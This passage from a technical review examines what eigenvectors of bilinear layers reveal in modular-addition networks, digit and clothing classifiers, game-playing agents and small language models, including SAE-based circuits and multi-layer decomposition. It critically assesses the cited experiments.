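| (v, v) | −p/4 |

Waves of different frequencies are also perpendicular, so each frequency adds four more nonzero eigenvalues. With p = 113 and five frequencies, the interaction matrix has ten eigenvalues of +28.25, ten of −28.25 and 206 zeros. Its effective rank is 20, compared with about 163 for a random symmetric matrix of the same width.

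Unlike in the AND example, the positive terms here are not misleading without the negative ones. If θ = 2πk(a + b − c)/p, the two positive terms add up to ½(1 + cos θ) and the two negative terms add up to −½(1 − cos θ). Either pair ranks the possible answers correctly by itself, so deleting all ten negative eigenvectors would halve the gaps between scores without changing any prediction.

This happens because a weights-only analysis covers inputs that never occur. The first number can't be both 3 and 8, so the weight on that pair of inputs never affects the output. Nearly half of the matrix's independent entries (12,656 of 25,651) are weights on impossible pairs like this. The derivation sets them to zero, and in Gromov's solution they average out as the layer gets wider. A trained network could give them other values and solve the task with ten non-zero eigenvalues instead of 20, so a count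 other than 20 wouldn't show that a network uses a different algorithm.

The task itself doesn't require low rank either. If the scores were exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, the interaction matrix would have 113 eigenvalues of +½ and 113 of −½, so it would have full rank and all its eigenvalues would be equal in magnitude. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that a sufficiently wide network of squaring neurons uses every frequency if it has the largest possible margin (the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, for a given size of weights). A network can therefore solve the task correctly with five frequencies or with all 56, but only the five-frequency solution has low rank.

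### When eigenvalues are equal

Reading eigenvectors one at a time is also a practical problem in modular addition, because when two eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues, only the plane they span is determined, not their individual directions. The same is true of Berkes and Wiskott's simulated visual cells.

For a single frequency, (u, u) and (v, −v) share the eigenvalue +p/4. Mixing them gives a wave in a shifted one way and a wave in b shifted equally far the other way. The size of the shift is arbitrary, but the frequency and the sum of the two phases are fixed. The algorithm depends on that sum, because Gromov's weights work only when the phases of a neuron's two input waves add up to the phase of its output wave.

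With five equally strong frequencies, ten eigenvectors share the same eigenvalue. An eigenvector solver could return ten vectors that each mix all five frequencies, and a plot of any one of them might look like noise even though the decomposition is exact. Analysing the ten-dimensional space as a whole solves this problem, for instance by checking which frequencies it contains.

Trained networks rarely use all their frequencies equally, which helps separate one frequency from another. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that each singular vector of the output matrix in a recurrent network trained on this task could be matched to a single frequency. Separating the two directions within a frequency is harder. Raising a by one and lowering b by one leaves the answer unchanged, and any interaction matrix that respects this symmetry has its wave-like eigenvectors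 in pairs with equal eigenvalues. In a real network the symmetry is only approximate, so the eigenvectors found in the plane each pair spans depend on small chance differences in training. Two training runs can therefore give different eigenvectors for the same computation.

### What trained networks do

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained a single bilinear layer with 64 hidden neurons to do addition modulo 113. They used 60% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training and kept the rest for validation. The layer showed grokking, meaning that it fitted its training data almost at once, but its validation accuracy jumped from chance to perfect only much later.

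The researchers also used a measure of how similar two layers' functions are to compare checkpoints from the whole run, and tracked the strength of each frequency. The mix of frequencies kept shifting after validation accuracy reached its maximum, and settled only near the end of the 100,000 training steps, when the loss also stopped falling. An eigendecomposition made when accuracy first became perfect would probably have shown a different mix from the final one, so perfect accuracy is a poor sign that the spectrum is ready to interpret.

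Frequencies don't always move this much. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network of squaring neurons for p = 23 that started with small weights and one frequency per neuron. The neurons kept their frequencies during training.

Nobody seems to have published the eigenvalues of a trained bilinear layer's interaction matrices on this task, so the prediction of four eigenvalues per frequency remains untested. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. Using p = 97, they took a network's scores for each answer over all pairs (a, b) and measured how evenly the power was spread over the possible waves. They measured this as an entropy, which is ln 97 ≈ 4.6 for the exact addition table. Bilinear networks reached about 3.5, and networks with ReLU or sigmoid neurons stayed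 below 2. They conclude that the bilinear networks had found the true structure, while the others had memorised a few isolated frequencies.

The numbers don't support that contrast very well. Each frequency counts as two waves, so a network with five equal frequencies has an entropy of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3, yet it answers every question correctly. The bilinear networks also compressed each number to 32 dimensions first, which limits the rank of each table to 32. A table that depends only on a + b can then have an entropy of at most ln 32 ≈ 3.5, so the bilinear networks were already at that maximum. The same limit affects the result for modular multiplication, where about 25 dimensions captured 90% of the table's energy, while a completely flat spectrum of 32 values would need 29.

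Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, examined the first weight matrix of a network with 128 squaring neurons, trained on addition modulo 97. Using SVD and an entropy-based formula, they measured an effective rank of 114.6 before training and about 116 when the network grokked, so by this measure the trained weights looked no simpler than random ones. At step 20,000, keeping the network's outputs within 10% of their original values required 122 of the 128 directions, but 65 were enough to preserve 99% of its test accuracy.

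The training objective is a likely reason. Training pushed this network towards an output of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, which is the full-rank table described above. The network had only partly reached that target by step 20,000, when the right answer's score typically led the best wrong one by 0.47 on test inputs, compared with 1 in the exact table. Mehendale and Chopra also trained the same kind of network with cross-entropy, which mainly rewards scoring the right answer above the others. By the end of that training, the number of directions needed to preserve the outputs had fallen to 81 or 70, depending on the learning rate.

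## What do the leading eigenvectors show in image classifiers?

Each eigenvector of an image classifier corresponds to an image, so we can look at it. We can't check a digit classifier's eigenvectors against a known algorithm, as we can for modular addition, because nobody knows in advance which algorithm a network should learn for recognising handwriting.

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes in the same format. An embedding matrix E turns an image's 784 pixels into a vector with 512 entries. A bilinear layer without biases and a classification head then turn that vector into ten scores, one per class. The head serves as the output matrix P, so each class has its own 512 × 512 interaction matrix.

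The eigenvectors of that matrix are directions in the embedding space, where their entries mean nothing to the eye. But the layer uses an eigenvector v only through its projection onto the embedded image, and

v·(Ex) = (Eᵀv)·x.

The vector Eᵀv has one entry per pixel, so we can draw it as a 28 × 28 image. Each entry is the exact weight of its pixel in the sum that the layer squares.

The pictures depend somewhat on where we do the decomposition. The eigenvectors are perpendicular in the embedding space, but the pictures generally aren't, because E stretches some directions more than others. If we instead multiplied E into W and V first and decomposed the resulting 784 × 784 matrix over pixels, we would get a different set of pictures that are perpendicular and describe the same network.

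### Strokes, digits and edges

For each digit, the top positive eigenvector either emphasises a stroke typical of that digit or looks like the whole digit. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues used a narrower model and found whole-digit pictures for 0, 2, 3 and 6 and partial ones for 4 and 5. They picked these eigenvectors by average activation instead of by eigenvalue, which they note favours complete-looking pictures because these overlap more with real images.

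The Fashion-MNIST eigenvectors look less like whole objects. Most are edge detectors for one place in the image, such as the gap between trouser legs or the neck of a pullover. The squaring makes this possible. When an eigenvector has a positive strip next to an equally strong negative one, the activation is large only if the image is much brighter under one strip than the other, regardless of which.

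Negative eigenvectors tend to pick out features that would turn the digit into a different one. An image that contains the pattern in the top negative eigenvector for 4 is most likely a 9. This eigenvector's eigenvalue, −0.22, is the largest in magnitude for 4, and the top positive one is 0.15. The classifier therefore identifies 4s partly by the absence of features found in other digits, which looking only at the top positive eigenvectors would miss.

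Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 differ noticeably from zero. The strongest positive ones run from 0.14 down to about 0.10, and the strongest negative ones from −0.18 to −0.10. The first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are harder to describe, but they generally respond to shapes a 5 shouldn't have, such as an upward curve in the top right, where its horizontal stroke belongs.

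The two top-stroke eigenvectors resemble the pair of striped patches in Berkes and Wiskott's simulated visual cells, and they probably serve a similar function. A single squared projection responds to a stroke in one fixed place, so tolerating small differences in handwriting requires at least two. Treating the two eigenvectors as separate concepts would be a mistake.

Reading eigenvectors one at a time can also mislead in other ways. In the narrower model, the three images that most activated the top eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector for 1 detects a horizontal line through the middle, which a 4 has and a 1 doesn't, so Pearce and colleagues expect the two activations to cancel on 4s. The second positive eigenvector contains 1s at one slant in its positive regions and at another slant in its negative regions. Either slant raises the score because the eigenvector's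 dot product with the input is squared, but the picture is hard to interpret unless the viewer knows to read the positive and negative regions separately.

The researchers wrote all these descriptions themselves. People can easily see part of a 5 in a picture when they already know it comes from the spectrum for 5. Asking people to match unlabelled eigenvectors to digits would be a fairer test.

### Explaining one prediction

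Since the eigenvector activations add up exactly to a digit's score, we can use them to explain a particular classification. Pearce and colleagues did this for a 2 that the model classified as a 7. Its top stroke was flatter than usual and its slanted stroke more upright. The model recognises 2s mostly by their curved top and their bottom line, and this image had only part of each. One eigenvector for 7 reached an activation of 4.67, while none for 2 or 8 exceeded 1.81. The negative eigenvectors contributed little, with no activation stronger than −0.87.

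The negative eigenvectors mattered more for a badly drawn 5 that the model classified correctly. The positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 responded about equally, since the image looked somewhat like all three. The model chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors suppressed it less, with a strongest negative activation of −0.72, compared with −2.09 and −2.51 for the other two digits.

The leading terms alone don't always predict the classifier's output. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) describes an image of a 3 that looks like a 9. The strongest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but many small negative terms lowered the score for 9 to just below the score for 3.

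### Do other training runs give the same pictures?

Pearce and colleagues applied Eckart and Young's repeat test to neural networks, training five models at each of six widths from 30 to 1,000. They compared eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between models of equal width, the top eigenvectors had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and similarity was generally higher for wider models.

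A similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 37 to 26 degrees, so the eigenvectors are similar but not identical. Two random images of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.04, but that baseline is too low because all digits have their ink in the middle of the frame, and the eigenvectors of different digits also overlap. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what all digit images have in common. Even so, the eigenvectors probably wouldn't agree this well across runs if they were accidents of the random starting weights.

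The match across widths was weaker in the earlier experiments of *Weight-based Decomposition*. Pearce and colleagues took each leading positive eigenvector of a 300-wide model and searched other models for the most similar one. The best match had a similarity of around 0.9 in models of the same width, for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit, but only 0.5 to 0.6 in models 30 wide. They argue that eigenvectors with such moderate similarity can still look alike as images, and show this for the digit 3. Searching for the best match is also more lenient than comparing the top eigenvector of each model, because a match counts even if the two eigenvectors are ranked differently.

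In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) repeated the decomposition on a gated layer whose gate function shrinks large values. The layer's eigenvectors again looked like digits and clothes, and the most important ones had a similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear layer. Oddly, these two architectures agreed better than two runs of the same one, perhaps because of differences in training. The eigenvectors describe the gated layer's computation only approximately, because the gate is not linear.

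Comparing single eigenvectors is also unreliable when eigenvalues are nearly equal, as in modular addition. For that task, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a measure that avoids the problem by comparing whole functions. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs that is harder to classify than MNIST, the measure detected a hidden trigger that researchers had trained into a classifier, although accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal it.

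### Overfitting in the corners

Without regularisation (any measure that discourages a network from fitting quirks of its training data), the eigenvectors are grainy, and some of their largest weights fall on pixels near the edge of the frame, where digits almost never have ink. Pearce and colleagues suspect that the network uses these pixels to fit a few unusual training images.

Adding random noise to every pixel during training removed most of this. If the noise has standard deviation s and the eigenvector has pixel weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the noise shifts an image's projection onto it by a random amount with variance s²(p₁² + p₂² + …). A large weight on a corner pixel therefore disturbs the score of every image but helps classify only a handful.

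Pearce and colleagues found that the kind of noise matters. Blacking or whiting out scattered pixels lowered both accuracy and readability. Smooth patches of noise worked worst and left the overfitting in place. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no visible difference. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, mainly removed small eigenvalues and left the eigenvectors much as they were, although the earlier paper had reported that it made the pictures less grainy.

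Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels made the eigenvectors smoother. With large shifts, the same pattern appeared at different positions in several eigenvectors, as expected if each can detect a pattern in only one place. Rotating the images by up to 40 degrees made the strokes in the pictures broader. Unless the researchers also added noise, neither change stopped the overfitting near the edges, which only turned into smoother blotches.

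Test accuracy stayed between 96.7% and 98.2% across these combinations of noise, shifting, rotation and blurring. Accuracy alone would therefore barely distinguish a network that relies on stray corner pixels from one that doesn't, but the eigenvectors make the difference obvious. This is probably the most practical result of the MNIST work. It also means that an accurate bilinear classifier doesn't always have readable eigenvectors. In the earlier experiments, a model trained with both noise and weight decay had clean eigenvector images, while a model trained with neither had messy ones at the same accuracy.

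### Do the eigenvectors affect predictions?

To test whether the network depends on these directions, Pearce and colleagues built faint patterns from the eigenvectors and added them to test images. They adjusted each pattern to activate one leading eigenvector without activating the others. They needed only the weights to do this, and didn't have to train or run the network. The patterns lowered accuracy more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, and pushed more of the errors towards the intended digit. They worked even on a model trained with noise.

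In a model without regularisation, the pattern still caused more errors than the shuffled version when confined to outer pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of images. So the corner weights do affect predictions, and they give the network a weakness that ordinary test images would rarely expose.

The eigenvector formula is exact, so it was already certain that a large enough push along any strong eigenvector would change the score. The experiment shows that a modest push is enough. Shuffling is a rather weak control, however, because it destroys every smooth shape in the pattern, and a smooth pattern unrelated to the eigenvectors might also have beaten the shuffled one. The experiment also doesn't confirm what people see in the pictures, since the pattern built from an eigenvector for 3 doesn't look like a 3, although the eigenvector does.

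### From digits to video games

Handwritten digits are close to a best case because each one sits in the middle of the frame at roughly the same size, so a fixed template works well. Pearce and colleagues expect that if digits could appear in any one quadrant of a larger image, a single eigenvector would combine unrelated shapes from all four. The task is also too easy for differences between designs to show. Abohwo and Mosen trained two-layer classifiers with five different gates, including the bilinear one, and all reached between 97.7% and 97.9% accuracy on MNIST.

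Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, applied the method to more varied images. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train agents on four simple video games from the ProcGen collection. The agents were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The bilinear version slides two filters and multiplies their outputs. A patch K pixels wide and high with n channels (colours in the input image, learned features further in) is a vector of nK² numbers. The product of the two filter outputs is an ordinary bilinear neuron acting on that vector, and its eigenvectors are small filters, which the researchers call eigenfilters. The bilinear agents played about as well as a similar network with ReLU, and sometimes better.

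In one game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. To get an output direction, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the network's activations for 2,000 mazes with cheese in a particular spot and 2,000 without. They used SVD to split the classifier's weights into channel patterns and positions, then decomposed the preceding layer along the strongest channel pattern. As with the digit 1, the top positive and negative eigenfilters make sense only together. The positive one responded to many things in the maze but most strongly to the cheese, and the negative one subtracted the other things, leaving the cheese signal.

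Oozeer and colleagues kept only one eigenvector for each possible action in the agent's last layer, and the agent still solved nearly all of its mazes. This is impressive because many of the deleted eigenvalues were far from zero, though the tests used only 20 mazes. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel in the convolutional layers deleted nothing, because each of those channels is the product of two filters and so has at most two non-zero eigenvalues. The finding that this restored full performance is therefore uninformative.

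The researchers had much more trouble interpreting these eigenvectors than Pearce and colleagues had with digits. Interpreting them without data was hard, and the images that activated an eigenvector most strongly usually didn't help. Depth is probably part of the reason. An eigenfilter in a later layer assigns weights to learned channels instead of pixels, so it can't be drawn directly as a picture.

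## What do the leading eigenvectors show in language models?

Eigenvectors in a language model are directions in the residual stream, so researchers have to describe them through text rather than pictures. Pearce and colleagues began in 2024 with a small transformer that had one attention layer, one bilinear MLP and 22 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To make the model easier to analyse, they left out biases and the normalisation layers that usually rescale vectors between steps.

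### Reading word patterns off the weights

In a one-layer model, the MLP's output goes straight to the unembedding, so each token's unembedding vector is a natural output direction. Let Q be the interaction matrix for a possible next token C, and let e be the embedding of the current token B. Then eᵀQe is how much the MLP adds to C's score because of B alone. B's embedding also reaches the unembedding without passing through the MLP. The sum of the two contributions measures how strongly the model has learned that C follows B.

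The strongest tokens preceding "girl" included "little", "young" and "birthday", and the strongest following it included "named", "who" and "hugged". The clearest pairs were in the direct path. The MLP mostly affected tokens whose continuation depends on context, such as "pre", which can begin "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer". Some pairs with large MLP weights looked strange, and the researchers suspect the cause is noise or the limited rank of the matrices.

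Q also contains patterns of three tokens. Suppose an attention head copies information from an earlier token A to B's position. If a is A's embedding and O is the head's OV matrix, the weight on A, B and C together is 2eᵀQ(Oa), which the model multiplies by the attention from B's position to A. Pearce and colleagues examined these weights with a quotation mark as C. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest were for a verb of speech, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon. They found this rule for opening reported speech without running the model on any text.

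A hundred weights are a tiny sample, though, because each head has about 16.8 million for every possible next token. Eigenvectors are a shorter summary, with at most 1,024 per next token in this model, ordered by strength.

### The eigenvectors for "swim"

Pearce and colleagues first decomposed the interaction matrix for the token "swim". The leading eigenvectors mostly captured grammar, responding to contexts in which any verb could follow. They therefore subtracted the average unembedding vector of nine other verbs, including "run", "climb" and "eat", from that of "swim" and decomposed the matrix for the difference.

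To interpret an eigenvector v, they found the passages that activated it most and marked each token's contribution. In this model, the MLP's input x is a sum of vectors that each come from one token, so v·x is a sum of one contribution per token. This step requires text, unlike the search for quotation patterns.

Most of the eigenvectors had a clear theme. For example, one positive eigenvector responded to sentences about an aquatic animal doing something, and a negative one responded to mentions of water that nobody swims in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

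The top positive eigenvector was polysemantic, which is a general problem with the method. It responded to the words "love to", where a verb should come next, and to passages about putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". Both patterns depended on the story being set at a pool or near water.

The strongest negative eigenvector lowered the score for "swim" in contexts full of swimming-related words, where one would expect the score to rise. Pearce and colleagues found similar eigenvectors for other output tokens. They hypothesize that attention has already added a crude prediction of "swim" to the residual stream, and that the MLP cancels it in favor of a prediction based on more of the context. If they are right, the eigenvector corrects another part of the model, and anyone who looked at the MLP alone would misunderstand it.

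### Why deeper models need a dictionary

In a model with several layers, the output of a middle MLP passes through further attention and MLP layers before it reaches the unembedding, so token scores are no longer the obvious thing to explain. Pearce and colleagues instead used SAE features as output directions in a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. They trained one SAE on the residual stream just before the MLP and another on the MLP's output.

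An SAE has an encoder direction for each feature, which measures how active the feature is, and a decoder direction, which is the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction. For an output feature, we want to explain the measurement, so its encoder direction serves as u and gives an interaction matrix Q. For the input, we want to know which vectors the MLP receives, so we write x as a sum of decoder directions, x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where each z is a feature's activation. Substituting this into xᵀQx gives

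output feature ≈ sum over all b and c of z_b z_c (f_bᵀQf_c).

The number f_bᵀQf_c is the weight on the pair of input features b and c. Computing these weights for every output feature rewrites the whole bilinear tensor in terms of features. An input dictionary of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million different pairs for each output feature, but only pairs in which both features are active contribute.

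This rewriting is approximate because the SAE reconstructs x imperfectly. The output SAE also keeps only the 30 strongest features at each position, so whether a feature is active depends partly on how strong the other features are, which Q doesn't capture.

The eigendecomposition avoids the first of these problems because it applies to Q itself, which depends on the output feature but not on the input dictionary. The input features are only needed afterwards, to work out what each eigenvector responds to. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, a plain-language summary of the work, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues argue that this partly solves feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. If the MLP treats those features alike, they should all project onto the same eigenvectors.

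### The negation circuit

The best-known result from the six-layer model is a small circuit for negation. It involves two output features in the fourth layer that activate on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One, which the researchers call "not-good", raises the scores of positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice". The other, "not-bad", raises the scores of "bad", "hurt" and "sad". A story about an unkind character might activate the not-good feature at "he was not", since "nice" is a likely next word.

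Pearce and colleagues looked at the 15 strongest interactions for the not-good feature. Input features for negative sentiment had large positive weights when paired with input features for negation. Neither kind had much weight when paired with itself, so the not-good feature needs both. One input feature for positive sentiment had the opposite effect. (The researchers once describe the main group of sentiment features as positive, but the rest of their account requires it to be negative.)

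The interaction matrix's two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, form the nearly opposite pair that a product of two inputs produces. If p and q are the input's projections onto the two eigenvectors, their joint contribution is

0.62p² − 0.66q² ≈ 0.62(p + 1.03q)(p − 1.03q).

The two directions in this product are almost perpendicular, at about 92 degrees.

A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the positive eigenvector responds strongly and they no longer cancel. The real input features lie along the directions of the product, so "AND" is the better description.

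The same product probably also explains the not-bad feature. The decoder directions of the two output features have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they point in nearly opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE needs a separate feature for each direction. Reversing an output direction reverses the sign of every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. If the encoder directions are as opposed as the decoder directions, negation activates one feature when combined with negative sentiment and the other when combined with positive sentiment.

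Pearce and colleagues also checked their labels with vectors from outside the input dictionary. When they projected the difference between the unembedding vectors of "bad" and "good" onto the eigenvectors, it fell in the same place as the sentiment features. The MLP's input for a text containing only the word "not" fell among the negation features.

An approximation using only these two eigenvectors correlated with the not-good feature's activation at 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The circuit is therefore a good partial account of the feature, but much of the variation comes from the other eigenvectors. The researchers say they picked this example by hand, so it shows that a readable circuit can exist but not how common such circuits are. They also don't report deleting the two eigenvectors to check whether the model stopped handling negation.

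### How many features are close to low rank?

For a broader test, Pearce and colleagues measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate each output feature. They used the TinyStories model and two bilinear models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. One FineWeb model had 162 million parameters and 12 layers, and the other had 335 million parameters and 16 layers. In each model they examined an MLP about two-thirds of the way through.

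The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Low correlations occurred mainly in features with weak activations.

A correlation of 0.75 means that the approximation accounts for 0.75², or about 56%, of the variance in a feature's activation. The remaining 44% comes from hundreds of other eigenvectors. That is still a lot for two terms to explain. As a rough comparison, suppose that the inputs were vectors of independent Gaussian noise and the test included all of them. The correlation with one eigenvector would then be

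|λ₁| / √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

which for a random symmetric 512 × 512 matrix is only about 0.09.

Real activations are not Gaussian and vary much more along some directions than others. A high correlation can therefore mean either that the interaction matrix is close to low rank or that typical inputs barely activate its other eigenvectors. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make the layer easier to understand on ordinary text.

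The researchers counted only inputs on which the feature was active, because they wanted to explain large activations and considered the rest mostly noise. This choice makes the test easier to pass. In an AND-like circuit, the negative eigenvector matters most when only one of the two inputs is present, and the test leaves out those cases. An approximation could therefore score well and still predict activity on many inputs where the feature is inactive, which may help explain why one eigenvector seems to do so well.

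### Does low rank belong to the model or to the dictionary?

The results depend heavily on how long the SAE was trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated every feature with two eigenvectors. "Loss recovered" in the table below measures how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real MLP output.

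| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than tripled, while the usual measures of SAE quality changed by only about 10%. In the SAEs with less training, the features fell into two groups, one with low correlations and one with high ones. With more training, they shifted towards high correlations and the two groups merged. Pearce and colleagues call this a hidden transition near convergence. The mean was still rising at the last doubling, so 0.59 is probably not its final value. These SAEs had 16 features for every dimension of the MLP's output, compared with four for the negation circuit, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the other experiments.

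The model's weights were identical in all five rows, so low rank can't be a property of the weights alone. A layer can have a simple interaction matrix for one output direction and a complicated one for another, so the claim that a layer is low-rank is incomplete unless it specifies the output directions. Digit classifiers don't raise this problem in the same way, because their ten classes supply the directions.

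The layer's training matters too, not just the dictionary. In a layer with random weights and 512 outputs, choosing an output direction gives us 511 free numbers, since its length doesn't affect the rank. Reducing a symmetric 512 × 512 matrix to rank r imposes (512 − r)(513 − r)/2 conditions. We can therefore reach rank 481, which imposes 496 conditions, but not rank 480, which imposes 528. This calculation concerns exact rank, while the experiment measured an approximation on real text. Still, it suggests that an SAE can find directions with very simple matrices only if training has put them into the layer.

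Most likely, the trained layer computes certain outputs in a simple way, and a well-trained SAE finds those outputs. This is encouraging for SAEs, because their training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few features and doesn't use the MLP's weights. Alternatively, longer training may produce features that respond to narrower sets of inputs, and a few eigenvectors can fit such features more easily. Pearce and colleagues found that how often a feature activates was mostly unrelated to how well the approximation worked, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. The same test on a model with random weights would be more decisive, but they don't report running it.

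Results for the same model can also depend on the dictionary. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparse activations. Individual features agreed by only 15–50%, but the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. Ordinary SAEs may not have this problem, but if they do, two researchers could correctly decompose the same MLP and report different eigenvectors because they started from different output features.

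### Larger models

Nobody seems to have published this test for a language model with more than 335 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, into a bilinear model but reported no eigenvectors from it. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) suggested decomposing quadratic approximations of ordinary transformer MLPs, but tested their method only on handwritten digits. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. They rank interpretability as the second least developed use of tensor methods, after tokenisation, and count the work on bilinear MLPs as one of only three substantive contributions.

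In the closest later work, Dooms and colleagues studied a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and examined the eigenvectors of their autoencoders' features. They projected the model's activations onto three of a feature's eigenvectors at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. One feature activated on references to the USA, with separate small clusters for the individual tokens of "U.S.". Another took opposite signs on the word "in", depending on whether a time or a place came next. A third arranged uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

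These examples suggest that some concepts in a larger model occupy several dimensions, so a list of single directions would split them up. Features limited to one eigenvector also reconstructed the activations less accurately than features that could combine several. But the eigenvectors come from the autoencoder's weights rather than Qwen's, so they describe how Qwen's activations are arranged but not how its MLPs compute them.

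Other researchers have studied the weights of larger models without using eigenvectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a method for interpreting SAE features in Gemma-2-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, from their direct interactions with the model's components. The method generates interpretations without any text. The researchers then delete features to check the predicted effects.

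*Circuit Insights* (2025) gives an example of how direct weights can mislead in a deep model. A feature in layer 20 activates on variants of the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it when the model is run on them. The feature gets its input from a feature in layer 18, which responds directly to its preferred token and has an extremely strong connection to the layer 20 feature.

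## Can the decomposition be carried through several layers?

An eigenvector of a middle layer is a direction in the space that the layer below writes to. We can therefore treat it as a new output direction, compute the lower layer's interaction matrix for it, and find the eigenvectors of that matrix. Pearce and colleagues proposed repeating this step for each lower layer, down to the input.

They tried it on a digit classifier with two bilinear layers. Let x be the first layer's input and h its output. Decomposing the second layer along a digit's unembedding vector gives terms of the form λᵢ(vᵢ·h)². Each vᵢ·h is a quadratic function of x, so it has its own eigenvectors aᵢⱼ and eigenvalues μᵢⱼ:

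score = Σᵢ λᵢ ( Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (aᵢⱼ·x)² )²

The decomposition is still exact. It forms a tree, with first-layer eigenvectors branching off each second-layer eigenvector. Squaring the outer bracket multiplies together the terms from eigenvectors on the same branch, while terms from separate branches are only added.

For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one, with eigenvectors labeled P and N here. For the digit 6, the first-layer eigenvectors that contribute positively to P showed sharp lines specific to a 6, and those that contribute negatively showed vague shapes of other digits. For N, the positive contributors showed sharp lines that don't belong in a 6, and the negative ones showed vague 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues hypothesize that this pattern separates real 6s from lookalikes, which activate the vague 6-like shapes under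 N without strongly activating the sharp lines under P. They found a similar pattern across the digits.

The algebra of opposite eigenvalues supports this. Let p and q be the projections of h onto P and N, and suppose the two eigenvalues are equally strong. Their joint contribution is then proportional to (p − q)(p + q), as in the negation circuit. The factor p − q adds up the evidence for a 6, sharp or vague, and subtracts the evidence for other digits. The factor p + q adds up the sharp lines of both kinds and subtracts the vague shapes. The product is positive for a sharp 6 and negative for a vague 6 or a sharp 7. It would also be positive for a vague shape resembling some other digit, so such images must either be rare or be handled by the classifier's weaker eigenvectors.

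### The number of branches

In a network 300 dimensions wide, each digit has 300 second-layer eigenvectors, and each of those has 300 first-layer eigenvectors, or 90,000 per digit. With L layers of width d, there are d^L per output direction. Six layers of width 512 would give about 18 quadrillion, and keeping only the ten strongest at each step would still leave a million. Pearce and colleagues expect full unrolling to be useful mainly as a theoretical tool for small networks without attention.

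Most of this tree is redundant. A 300-dimensional space has only 300 independent directions, so all 90,000 eigenvectors can be written as combinations of at most 300 of them. There are so many because each branch has its own set of directions, even at the same connection between layers. The alternative is to choose one set of directions for each connection and share it across all branches.

### χ-nets and the ODT algorithm

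Thomas Dooms, Ward Gauderis and two colleagues took this approach in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. Their χ-net consists of an embedding matrix, a stack of bilinear layers with biases, and an unembedding matrix. Each layer doubles the number of inputs that can be multiplied together, so three layers can compute products of up to eight pixels.

In principle, we could write the whole network as a single array with a weight for every class and every combination of eight pixels. For a 32 × 32 image plus the constant input, this would take about 10²⁴ weights per class. The layers define the same array with far fewer weights. The third layer multiplies two copies of the second layer's output, which are built from four copies of the first layer's output, which are built from eight copies of the embedded image. All copies of a layer have the same weights, so a calculation for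 one copy holds for the others.

The ODT algorithm (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation, truncation) uses this repetition to find the singular vectors of the full array at each connection without building the array.

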